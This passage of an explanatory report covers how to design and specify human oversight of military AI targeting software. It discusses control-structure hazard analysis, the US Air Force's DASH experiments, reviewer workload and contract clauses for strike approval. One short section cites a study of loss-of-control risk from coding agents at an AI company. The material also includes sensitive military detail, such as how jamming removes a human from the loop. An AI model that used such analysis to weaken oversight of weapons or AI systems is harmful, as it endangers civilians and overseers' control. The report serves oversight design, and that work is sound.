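| Commanders, lawyers and engineers (loop 5) | Set the rules, the threshold and the software version | How each setting changes what the others see and do | Summaries of strikes, corrections and errors |

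Only the weapon gets all the information it needs. The officer has to know what the building is used for now, but gets an undated description. The officer also learns where the weapon hit, but can do nothing more about that strike. The analysts could use that information to correct the database, but they hear of it only if somebody thinks to tell them. Leveson and Thomas list both faults among those that a drawing alone can expose: a controller without the feedback it needs, and feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it.

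The two kinds of arrow also separate control from information, as Wilson and colleagues want, and make a missing return path easy to spot.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The analyst next looks for circumstances in which each command in the diagram would create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways a command can do so, and call the list provably complete. The four are listed below as they apply to the officer's approval.

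| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The officer does not approve a strike on an ammunition store while the enemy is loading trucks there for an attack |
| Wrongly given | The officer approves a strike on a building after the enemy has left it |
| Mistimed | The officer approves a strike before anyone has finished checking who is nearby |
| Wrong duration | An approval stays open for twelve hours, and the crew uses it after a market has opened next door |

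"Wrongly given" also covers a command of the wrong size, such as approval for a much larger bomb than the target needs. The analyst has to describe the actual circumstances, such as "after the enemy has left". The phrase "when the officer wrongly thinks the enemy is there" already includes an explanation, which belongs in the next step. The analyst also can't drop an item because a safeguard exists, so the wrongful approval stays on the list even if the pilot could still abort.

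Duration applies only to commands that last. An approval that a crew may act on hours later is one of these, even though the officer gives it only once. It lasts until someone withdraws it, so the writer has to decide when it expires.

The same four headings apply to the analysts' command to remove an entry. For the warehouse, the dangerous case is "not given", where no analyst removes the entry after the army moves out. A list of approval points would omit this case because it records only moments when somebody acts.

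### Tracing the causes

A controller may issue an unsafe command because it breaks down, follows a poor procedure, receives a bad command from above or has a false picture of the process. The picture may be false because feedback is wrong, late or missing, or because the controller misreads it. A good command can also fail on the way, as when an abort signal reaches a weapon too late.

The officer in the cell believed that the warehouse was a working ammunition store. Suppose the database records when an analyst last checked each entry, but the approval screen does not show this date. The officer then gets no feedback on the age of the record. The procedure does not reveal it either, because it only requires comparing the coordinates with the entry and the strike with the rules.

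Leveson and Thomas want the analysis to continue until it explains why the feedback is missing. The contract may have listed the data to show on the screen and left out the date because nobody thought of it. The analysts work from incoming reports. When the army left, reports about the warehouse stopped, so its entry looked the same as one for a place where nothing had changed. A similar error can occur in aircraft. When the wheels lock on a wet runway, a sensor correctly reports a wheel speed of zero, and a computer may register the aircraft as stopped while it is still sliding.

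A list of approval points for this cell would show that the commander approves the threshold, the planner selects the option and the officer approves the strike. Each step has a name beside it, so an inspector would probably pass all three. STPA also shows that the officer cannot find out how old the record is, that nothing prompts the analysts to recheck it, and that the harm required both faults. If the screen had shown the old record's date, someone might have phoned to check it, and an up-to-date record would have done no damage even without a date. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to write whole scenarios because a list of causes does not show how they combine.

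For each cause, the analyst should also work out how an adversary could bring it about. An enemy who wanted the cell to waste weapons, or to kill civilians in front of cameras, could stage a few truck visits to keep an outdated entry active.

Another pattern to look for is a command that loosens something without a counterpart that tightens it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to apply STPA and two related methods to a typical AI company that uses coding agents internally. The documents identified someone who could widen an AI system's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. They also specified who or what enforces several controls, such as the list of commands an agent may run, but not who writes the policy behind them. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have such people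 without saying so. Still, matching each loosening command with a tightening one and the person responsible takes minutes, and the check suits a targeting cell well. In the planning cell, a new report prompts an analyst to add a target, but nothing prompts anyone to remove one.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of mapping finds more than reading the official paperwork does. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues studied software that advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who qualifies for welfare, another system in which a person formally decides. The city's public register already described the data, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. Eight participants from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices helped to map the system and exposed hazards that the register alone did not, including a slow decline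 in performance and people being unable to contest wrong decisions. The study is small, and it is better evidence against relying on a register than for choosing STPA over rival methods.

### What other maps reveal

The US Air Force has its own map, the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. It began in 2022, when Brigadier General Jeff Valenzia complained to a reporter that the service put battle management functions "all over the place" without knowing how they interacted, according to FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*. Valenzia's team divided battle management into 13 subfunctions. They chose to describe what any battle manager must do because they could learn from observing existing headquarters how people worked, but not whether they worked well.

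The model now has 52 subfunctions, spread over battle command, planning, analysis and management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes each as a specific choice and the information needed to make it. The choices feed into one another. In "perceive actionable entity", the battle manager decides whether an object should become a target. An official told Breaking Defense that an "entity" can also be a relationship or an event (*AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*). "Match effectors" is the choice of a weapon for the target, and "generate battle courses of action" turns that pairing into a plan.

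The Air Force wants the model mainly to help divide work between people and machines. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who led its development, says in Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* that breaking command into its elements shows which tasks suit machines and which require people. Companies can then build a tool for a single decision, and the Air Force has tested several such tools in experiments.

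The model is useful to someone writing an oversight requirement because it pairs each choice with the information needed to make it. To fill in "perceive actionable entity" for the warehouse, the writer would have to list what a person needs to know about a building before calling it a target, and that list might well include the date of the last check. The model's weakness is that it is a catalogue of functions. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, objects that breaking a system into functions does not help an analyst find a needed function that is missing, or one that is unsafe as designed. The catalogue could omit rechecking old entries without anyone noticing. According to AFCEA's *Air Force Pursues ABMS Modeling Effort*, the Air Force team also removed supporting infrastructure from the original model, which it did not consider battle management. This made the model simpler, but a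 shared database could easily be left out along with the servers.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the people who oversee AI. Its framework has a *task layer*, which consists of the job, the AI system, any people who use it and the organisation around them. This is surrounded by an *oversight layer* with its own people, tools and organisation. The oversight layer receives information from the task layer for monitoring and sends interventions back.

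They further divide oversight into three types. *Real-time* overseers halt or correct single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic* overseers review aggregate results, often over days or weeks, and may retrain the model or change how people use it. *Compliance* overseers enforce laws and contracts. In the hospital example, software flags possible bleeding on brain scans to help a radiologist make the diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the software's performance.

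Under the framework, the approving officer in the planning cell may not be an overseer at all. The officer uses the software's output to do a job, much like the radiologist whom Gaube and colleagues place in the task layer. (They also give a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as an example of real-time oversight, so one person can be both.) If the officer belongs to the task layer, the cell needs someone else to look across all the strikes and entries. A systemic overseer who sorted the 400 entries by age would have found the warehouse in a few minutes. The framework is less good at showing nested loops because it places overseers around a single task. A writer would have to draw it five times for the cell and then add what passes between the loops.

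The *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework*, designed for autonomous weapons, adds time as a dimension. It is a grid whose rows are the technical layer, the socio-technical layer where people work with the machine, and the governance layer of institutions above them. The columns are the periods before, during and after a weapon's deployment. Its designers tried it out on controls that the Dutch military uses, roughly as follows.

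| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting cycle | Evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, area of operations | Forward air controller's control over weapon release | Report on each use of a weapon |
| Technical | Setting for how tightly people control the weapon | The weapon's own guidance, if it has any | Damage assessment |

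When the designers first filled the grid from academic literature, they left the square for governance during deployment empty because they found no process by which an institution oversees a weapon while forces are using it. In the Dutch version, the targeting cycle fills that square, but the military runs the cycle itself and no independent body monitors it. For a fully autonomous weapon, a second square is also empty, because nobody directs the weapon's particular actions once it is operating.

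Loops 4 and 5 run over weeks and months, so an inspector from outside the chain of command, with the right clearance, could review the target database once a week during a battle without delaying any strikes. These reviews could have caught the warehouse entry, which was wrong for five months. Commanders would object to an outsider having a veto during a battle, and could reasonably do so for the officer's four-minute decisions.

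The grid also showed that findings from Dutch reviews often fail to influence the next mandate, partly because a national government writes the review while the UN or NATO writes the mandate. But a filled square proves only that a control exists. The cell's target database would fill a square even if some of its entries were out of date. Of the four maps, only the control structure connects each command to the feedback that informs it, so it should come first, with the others used to check for anything it left out.

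### Where to stop, and when to redraw

Any decision can be split into smaller ones, and the analysis grows quickly. Five controllers with three commands each give 15 commands. If each command can go wrong in four ways, that makes 60 questions. Giving each of the Air Force's 52 choices one command would make 208 questions, and tracing causes would add more work. For something as complicated as helicopter operations, STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements, according to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), and engineers then struggle to rank them.

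Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few broad boxes and adding detail later. A reasonable stopping rule is to split a box only if its parts have different people in charge, different information or different deadlines. "Planners with ranking software" should be split under this rule because the software receives 60 entries and the planner sees ten. A single box would not show which of them dropped an option. STPA is also least developed for mixed boxes like this one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to AI but does not fully cover controllers that are part human and part machine, systems with several AI agents, or systems with no single controller.

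Shared components are easy to miss because a control structure shows functions, not the databases and models that support them. The planner, the officer and the assessor who judges the strike appear as separate boxes, so a reader may count three checks. If all three rely on the same database entry, those checks are not independent. The analyst should draw each database and each model once, with a line to everything that uses it. The lines also show what a change to one component could affect, which matters even when the change is an improvement. The National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022) warns that improving one model may reduce overall accuracy if its remaining errors coincide more closely with those of other components.

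Two competent analysts will draw different maps of the same cell. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for such methods, which open the analyst's judgements to inspection but do not remove them. De Troya and colleagues see the choice of what to include as political. A map drawn only by the cell's staff and its supplier may well omit the people who live near the targets and any way for them to report a mistake. It takes little effort to have two people draw the structure separately and then argue over the differences, and they are likely to argue about boxes that no one is clearly responsible for.

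Even a good map describes the system only as it was on the day someone drew it. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) extends the method to software that adapts itself while running, but people also change a headquarters, usually in small steps. Suppose the commander lowers the threshold once a month, and each time about a tenth more entries get through. After seven months the software is ranking 117 entries instead of 60. If the planners send forward strikes in proportion and the officer gets no extra time, the time for each strike falls from four minutes to about two. Carlucci and colleagues found the same problem in software companies, where reviewers check each change but not the combined effect. Because none of this alters a box or arrow in the cell's diagram, the map also needs to show the number of entries, the number of strikes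 and the minutes available for each strike, with the date on which someone last counted them.

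## Choosing the human's role in each loop

Once a map shows how many decisions each loop produces and how long people have to make each one, the writer can choose what people should do in each loop. People can approve each act, watch and intervene, set bounds in advance, or review afterwards.

| Role | If the person does nothing | What the person needs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each act | Nothing happens | Time and evidence for every case | Approving turns into a habit |
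| Watch and intervene | The system goes ahead | A warning early enough to stop it | The veto comes too late |
| Set bounds in advance | The system keeps working within the bounds | Good knowledge of the conditions it will meet | Conditions change |
| Review afterwards | The result stands | Records, and authority to change what happens next | The harm comes before the review |

Most loops need more than one of these roles, and the human time required often decides which comes first. Approval takes more time as the number of acts grows, so people soon can't keep up with faster software. Setting bounds takes about as much work for ten acts as for ten thousand, and reviewers can choose how large a sample to inspect.

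### Automatic at one stage, manual at another

People can also have different roles within a single loop. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. An older scale, which Sheridan helped devise, rated a whole system from one to ten, so more automation always meant less human control.

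In the planning cell, gathering and analysis are automatic, because the software takes in reports and scores the entries. The planners and the officer make the decision, and acting is automatic again because the weapon steers itself. A supplier could truthfully call the planning cell "human in the loop" even though people do only one of its four stages. On a ship under missile attack, the decision may also be automatic, with a supervisor who can stop it. In the target database, reports reach the analysts automatically, but the analysts work out what each report means and edit the entries themselves.

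Automating one stage changes the work that people do at the others. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge each choice mainly by its effect on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Software that ranks targets saves planners hours, but a planner who hasn't ranked any by hand for a year may not notice an odd ranking. White (2026), an official at the US Army War College, would counter this with surprise audits in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine-made plan. Steering a bomb is safer to automate in this respect, because planners don't need that skill.

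### Levels of control that depend on the weapon and the place

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) argue that governments and campaigners have often made the mistake of looking for one rule that fits every weapon. The Dutch government, for instance, held that commanders exercise enough control when they plan a mission. That may work for targets whose position they already know, but it works badly for a weapon like the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars, long enough for civilians to arrive. A ban on all autonomy would be too restrictive, since it would cover defences that hardly anyone objects to, such as Iron Dome and other systems that intercept shells and missiles.

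Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to do three jobs with any weapon: stop a malfunction before it harms civilians, answer legally for what the weapon does, and make the life-and-death decisions themselves. If-then "bridge rules" determine how closely people must control the weapon to do these jobs. The "if" part covers the mission (attack or defence, people or equipment), the place (especially whether civilians are there) and how the weapon works. The "then" part assigns one of five levels of human control.

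| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere (default) |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Anywhere (default) |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets planned in advance; attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
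| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can veto | Defence against equipment only |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Nowhere |

States would have to agree jointly on any exception allowing level 3 or 4. Long loitering, learned behaviour and swarming make a weapon less predictable, which is a reason to prefer level 1 or 2. Limits on where and when the weapon operates make level 5 acceptable only if they are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target.

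The British Brimstone missile shows how hard it is to draw that last line. An older version searched for its own targets inside a box that an operator had marked out. The Royal Air Force found this incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan and had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser. A decision in the outermost loop changed the human's role in the innermost one. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the original mode a borderline case but would not exempt it.

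Their scheme concerns weapons, but its levels also fit the planning cell. A planner there chooses three options from ten, which is level 2, so the warehouse strike would have met the default. The levels specify who picks the target, but not what that person knows about it. For targets planned in advance, Amoroso and Tamburrini add a condition that the person approving the attack must confirm that nothing has changed that might make the attack unlawful. The officer with the undated entry could not have confirmed this. A specification that uses the levels should also apply this condition, at level 2 as well as level 3.

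### Command intent written into software

A final approval comes too late to affect the ranking, and approving every earlier step takes too long. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose avoiding both problems by building the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints it may not break and weights that influence its choices. They call this Synthesized Command and Control.

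The mathematics comes from signal processing. A function A(f) describes the system's behaviour by frequency, meaning how quickly each part of it changes. The slow components are lasting matters such as policy and mission aims, and the fast ones are reactions to local events. A weighting function W(f) turns each component up or down, as an equaliser does with sound, to give the governed behaviour S(f). Nobody could write this into a contract yet, because Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision such as ranking one warehouse above another. They also use S(f) inconsistently, for the system's actual behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in their diagram's caption.

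Constraints and weights are easier to apply. For example, the cell's software might rate each target from 0 to 10 for its importance to enemy supplies and for the danger to civilians, then score it as three times the first rating minus twice the second. A depot rated 8 for supplies and 3 for danger would score 18, ahead of a depot rated 6 and 1, which would score 16. If the commander raises the weight on danger from two to four, the scores become 12 and 14 and the order reverses. This one decision affects every later ranking, so a person with the right authority should make it and record the reason.

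But intent written beforehand cannot cover a case that nobody thought of. If the enemy moved prisoners of war into the higher-scoring depot, a planner who read the report would drop the target at once. The formula has terms for supplies and civilians but none for prisoners, so the depot would still rank first. White raises a related problem with commanders setting conditions in advance for a machine to act on. Models trained on past data cannot predict "Black Swan" events, and a creative enemy could use one to hide its actions.

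*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an earlier version of the proposal, offers some protection by requiring human approval at set thresholds of escalation and a log that others can audit. But a checkpoint helps only if the surprise triggers it, and prisoners in a depot would not raise any score. White recommends making restraint the automatic response to uncertainty, and requiring near-certainty from the software in a tense crisis but less in fast defensive combat. This is sensible for most attacks, though a ship with a missile coming at it cannot safely wait. White's approach would not have saved the warehouse either, because the entry described an ammunition store and gave the software no grounds for uncertainty. Built-in intent can replace approval of each ranking, but someone who reads the incoming reports still needs the power to halt a strike.

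### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Much of the public evidence on how people and software compare at this work comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week events in Las Vegas. Programmers from several companies and the Air Force write tools for one choice in the Transformational Model, and battle managers try them in simulated combat. The Air Force has not named the companies, and its own officers and public affairs staff supply most of the figures.

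DASH 1, held in April 2025, dealt with which actions are possible, permitted and desirable against something battle managers have detected. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. Average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, at a similar error rate. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the battle managers used the software second.

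DASH 2 was the weapon-matching experiment in which two companies each produced some 300 options per problem. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* dates it to July 2025, two months earlier than SIGNAL Media does. Crews without the new software served as the comparison, and one battle manager said the whole process took them about ten minutes. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same overall accuracy. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single fix would have raised that above 90%.

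Officials' accounts of how much faster AI is differ widely. Colonel Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a factor of about 400 from a general's statement that people wrote three plans in 16 minutes and AI wrote ten in about eight seconds. The larger figure counts plans per minute, whether or not they would work, and the general said that some would not. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. A reviewer would need far longer to find such a subtle error than the software took to make it.

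In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to planning whole courses of action, such as carrying out an air strike or protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

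That compares the best of seven teams' tools with people in general, under conditions that were hard on the people. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put the human participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written parts for its software. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers added its effects by hand. Weather was behind the best-documented error in DASH 2.

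The result is good evidence that software with well-prepared data can outperform stressed people at unfamiliar planning, but weaker evidence that it can outperform specialists doing familiar work with their own systems. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. Still, the companies had only two weeks to write the software, so a specification should assume that later versions will be better.

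In May 2026 the Air Force joined tools for all three tasks into one workflow. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain who took part and estimated that the software let the team do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken. The analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared in July. Joining tools also lets errors build up. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in 73% of cases.

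Another DASH took place in July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley's article on the event quotes a researcher who found that well-designed software frees up operators' attention, but it gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

All the published numbers measure how quickly and how well people and software produce plans. Someone choosing a human role also needs to know what share of bad plans a reviewer catches and how long the review takes.

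### How many decisions people can check

The software in DASH 2 produced 6,000 options in an hour. Checking each for 30 seconds would take 50 hours, and even the 300 options for a single problem would take two and a half. If 70% of the 6,000 were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and even at 97% there would be 180 invalid options.

The ranking therefore largely determines which option is chosen. In DASH 2, the software ranked its options by the commander's intent and often gave reasons, which made battle managers more confident. But reasons for the top option don't show whether a better one is ranked much lower.

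The sorting test needs only a small sample of hidden options. If 5% of the hidden options should have been shown on the screen, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The chance of finding one is somewhat lower, because the reviewer also has to recognise it. At two minutes per option, the review would take two hours.

When people have to approve each case, the useful measure is *utilisation*, the share of reviewers' time that reviewing takes up:

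utilisation = arrivals per hour × hours per review ÷ number of reviewers

Forty nominations an hour, at six minutes each, create four hours of work every hour. Four reviewers would be 100% utilised, and five would be 80% utilised. Four is too few because nominations do not arrive evenly. Reviewers cannot save idle time for the next rush, and the backlog from that rush never clears.

Standard queueing theory can roughly estimate the delay. If nominations arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait for review is a little over three minutes with five reviewers and less than one minute with six. Waits are longer at busy times. These estimates also assume that reviewers have no other duties and take no breaks, so the actual roster has to be larger.

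Suppose the software speeds up and sends 60 nominations an hour to the same five people, who can finish only 50. After three hours, 30 nominations are waiting, and a new one waits 36 minutes. The reviewers may avoid this backlog by cutting each review to five minutes, but at 100 nominations an hour they would have only three minutes for each. A commander who looked only at the length of the queue would see nothing wrong. Press reports from Gaza describe reviews that lasted seconds. The writer should set a minimum review time and let excess nominations wait.

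The same formula makes the four-minute limit in the planning cell look odd, because three approvals a shift put the officer's utilisation below 2%. At forty minutes each, the approvals would take two hours, and the officer would have time to ask the analysts when anyone last looked at the warehouse. The limit could be justified only if the officer had to approve all three strikes at once or had other duties.

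### How many systems one person can supervise

A person who supervises several drones or weapons divides attention among machines that mostly run themselves. *Fan-out* is the number of such machines that one person can control effectively. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot stays active and how long a person spends interacting with it. The usual formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

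*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) defines *neglect time* as how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a set threshold, and *interaction time* as how long it takes to bring the performance back up. *Fan-out*, the number of robots one operator can control, is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the robot the operator is attending to. If each drone needs one minute of attention after nine minutes alone, the fan-out is ten.

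A fan-out of ten is optimistic because it leaves out two delays that Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) include: the time a drone waits while the operator deals with other drones, and the time the operator needs to respond to a new situation. Both should be added to the interaction time. If all three times are one minute, the fan-out becomes 9 ÷ 3 + 1, or four.

Measured ratios range from two or three operators per robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots, and later research suggests that the common formulas overestimate how many robots one person can control. ZME Science describes a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person managed a mixed swarm of more than 100 robots with only brief moments of overload. The result depends heavily on how much the robots do by themselves.

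It also depends on what the person has to do. Fan-out measures how many machines an operator can keep working, so a high figure doesn't mean the operator can judge an attack by each of them. If three drones find possible targets in the same minute, and each judgement takes four minutes, the last drone waits eight minutes before the operator looks at its target. Where a person has to judge every attack, the writer should count the attacks and use utilisation instead.

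Fan-out is more useful for an abort command. Suppose a weapon flies for 40 seconds and an observer needs 15 seconds to check where it is heading. That leaves 25 seconds of neglect time, so fan-out is 25 ÷ 15 + 1, or about 2.7, and one observer can watch at most two weapons. If the abort command stops working ten seconds before impact, neglect time falls to 15 seconds, and an observer watching two weapons has no time to spare.

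### A role for each loop

The sorting test shows which decisions need a person's judgement, and the workload figures show where a person has time to exercise it. The following roles for the planning cell are based on both.

| Loop | Main role | Backup | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapon guidance | Set bounds before launch | Watch and abort, if the flight is long enough | Corrections come too fast to approve and need no legal judgement |
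| 2. Engagement approval | Approve each strike | Review the results afterwards | Nobody can undo a strike, and three in a shift leave plenty of time |
| 3. Planning | Set the weights and limits for the ranking | Sample the options that it hides | The software produces far more options than people can read |
| 4. Target database | Approve each entry again by a fixed date | Review the oldest entries weekly | An error can last for months and affects every later strike |
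| 5. Rules, thresholds and model versions | Approve each change | Review the combined effect of recent changes | Changes are rare, and each affects all the other loops |

Planners in loop 3 still choose among the options on the screen, but that choice does not count as oversight of the ranking.

The biggest change is in loop 4, where an entry used to stay until someone removed it. Under the new role, it lapses unless an analyst renews it. With 400 entries and a 90-day limit, analysts have to recheck between four and five a day. At 45 minutes each, that takes about three hours and twenty minutes a day, which one analyst can manage. An analyst would have had to recheck the warehouse twice in the eight months when nobody looked at it, the second time three months after the army left and two months before the strike.

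Having the officer in loop 2 watch and intervene instead would save at most 12 minutes a shift, which is too little to justify a weapon that launches even when the officer is away from the desk.

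## Writing the oversight requirements

The officer in loop 2 has to approve each strike. If a contract expresses this as "a human shall remain in the loop", a supplier could comply by having a clerk press a key every five seconds. The wording doesn't specify which loop or decision it covers, who the human is, what that person has to see, how much time they get, or what happens if they leave the desk. It also doesn't limit what they may approve or require any record.

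In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Dstl define a requirement as a statement that is unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for the product to be acceptable. They draw on four years of work by a NATO research group on human control of AI. The group drafted model requirements for six aspects of control: freedom to choose, power to change what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour.

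One of these requires a system to give trained people "sufficient time" to understand the situation, decide and act. The phrase is in square brackets because each project must replace it with something measurable and add a matching acceptance test. If a contract copies the phrase unchanged, the requirement is no easier to check than one that calls for "a human in the loop".

### A clause for engagement approval

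The table below replaces the original sentence with eight requirements for loop 2, using illustrative figures. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (NATO Science and Technology Organization, 2025), covers 17 possible methods of keeping control and offers no universal solution. Each force therefore has to work out its own figures.

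| Item | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Each approval shall cover one target, one aim point and one type of weapon | Try to use an approval for a second aim point |
| Who decides | The officer shall be on the commander's list and have passed the cell's examination within 12 months | Log in with an expired qualification |
| Evidence | The screen shall show the building's present use, the evidence for it and its date, the people expected nearby, and any similar target that would endanger fewer civilians | Load a record with no date and try to approve |
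| Minimum review time | The system shall not accept an approval until the file has been open for 20 minutes | Try to approve after five |
| Bounds | The target shall be in the commander's area and on the list of permitted types; an approval shall expire after one hour | Enter a target outside the area; try to use an old approval |
| No answer or lost link | The strike shall not go ahead; the request shall pass to a deputy after 40 minutes and lapse after two hours | Leave the desk empty, then unplug the network |
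| Going up a level | The commander shall decide if the estimate exceeds five civilian deaths, or if the officer and the planner disagree about the building's use | Enter an estimate of six |
| Record | The system shall store what the officer saw, the decision, the reason, the times and the software version | Reconstruct last week's decisions from the log |

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends formal qualifications for people who use decision-support software in lethal operations, and regular certification of their whole unit. It also recommends that each unit have a "responsible AI officer" to document the software's flaws and users' mistakes, much as safety officers already document accidents. Someone needs to read the log, and this officer is an obvious choice.

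A 20-minute minimum review time removes the reward for hurrying, but it cannot ensure that the officer studies the file. The delay is a disadvantage when the enemy really is loading trucks for an attack. The commander could be allowed to shorten the time for a single strike, provided that the system records who did it and why. If the log shows ten such exceptions a week, the minimum is being routinely bypassed.

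Showing the officer more evidence isn't always better. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) warns that displays meant to explain an AI system's reasoning make the operator's job more complex and can weaken control. The officer needs the date of the evidence far more than a chart of how the software weighted it.

Puscas quotes a useful list of bounds on a weapon's use from the chair's summary of UN talks in 2020: its tasks, target profiles, period of operation and area of movement. CSET would have commanders set the time, place and context for using decision-support software too, because AI tends to fail in settings that differ from its training data. A commander could, for instance, switch off an image classifier in snow.

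Writers can check for gaps in their requirements using a list of 565 risk questions about autonomous systems, which CNA (2021), an American defence research organisation, collected from hundreds of documents. CNA designed each question so that a writer could easily turn it into a "shall" statement for a contract, but this rewording doesn't make it measurable. For example, "Can the operator understand why the system chose this target?" becomes "The operator shall be able to understand why the system chose this target", which still doesn't specify what to test. A better version would require 18 out of 20 trained officers to identify, from the screen alone, which report led the software to classify a building as an ammunition store.

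### When nobody answers

The hardest entry in the table is what the system does when it requests a decision and gets no answer. The clause above requires it to stop. That suits a planned strike on a building, which can nearly always wait for the deputy, but not the defense of a ship from a missile twenty seconds away.

A rough calculation shows what drives the difference. Let *p* be the probability that the target is what the system takes it for, *W* the harm from waiting if the system is right, and *H* the harm from attacking if it is wrong. Attacking does less expected harm than waiting when

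*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* ÷ (*W* + *H*)

If the ship has a crew of 200 and the object on the radar might be an airliner carrying 150 people, the threshold is 150 ÷ 350, or 43%. At the warehouse, if a day's delay would lead to one soldier's death on average and a mistaken strike would kill 12 civilians, the threshold is 12 ÷ 13, or 92%. It rises above 99% if a deputy will answer within hours and the shorter delay would lead to only a tenth as many deaths on average.

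This arithmetic can check a default, but it does not authorize firing. A crew cannot lawfully shoot at something that is as likely as not an airliner just because the ship has more people on it. The writer should set the bounds so that *p* is close to 1 for anything inside them, for example by admitting only objects that fly faster and lower than any airliner. Silence can then mean proceed, but no default will solve the ship's problem if the bounds are looser than this.

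US policy leaves open whether a weapon that loses its radio link should stop or carry on. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to minimise failures but adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". A weapon must stop or ask for further input when it cannot stay within its limits of time and place, so one that loses its link but stays within those limits may apparently carry on. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications could not pick targets that no operator had already selected. The 2023 text mentions degraded communications only in its definition of a failure, so a contract has to supply its own rule.

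A lost link differs from an unanswered request because an enemy can cause it. According to the European Defence Agency's *TAID Annex 05 Human Factors*, forces lost many armed drones as soon as jamming cut the signal, so developers added AI that keeps tracking the target and steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The agency points out that this turns a remote-controlled system into an autonomous one. If a system is set to proceed when the link is lost, an enemy can remove the human from the loop by jamming the signal, and if it is set to stop, the enemy can use the same jamming to keep the force from using its weapons.

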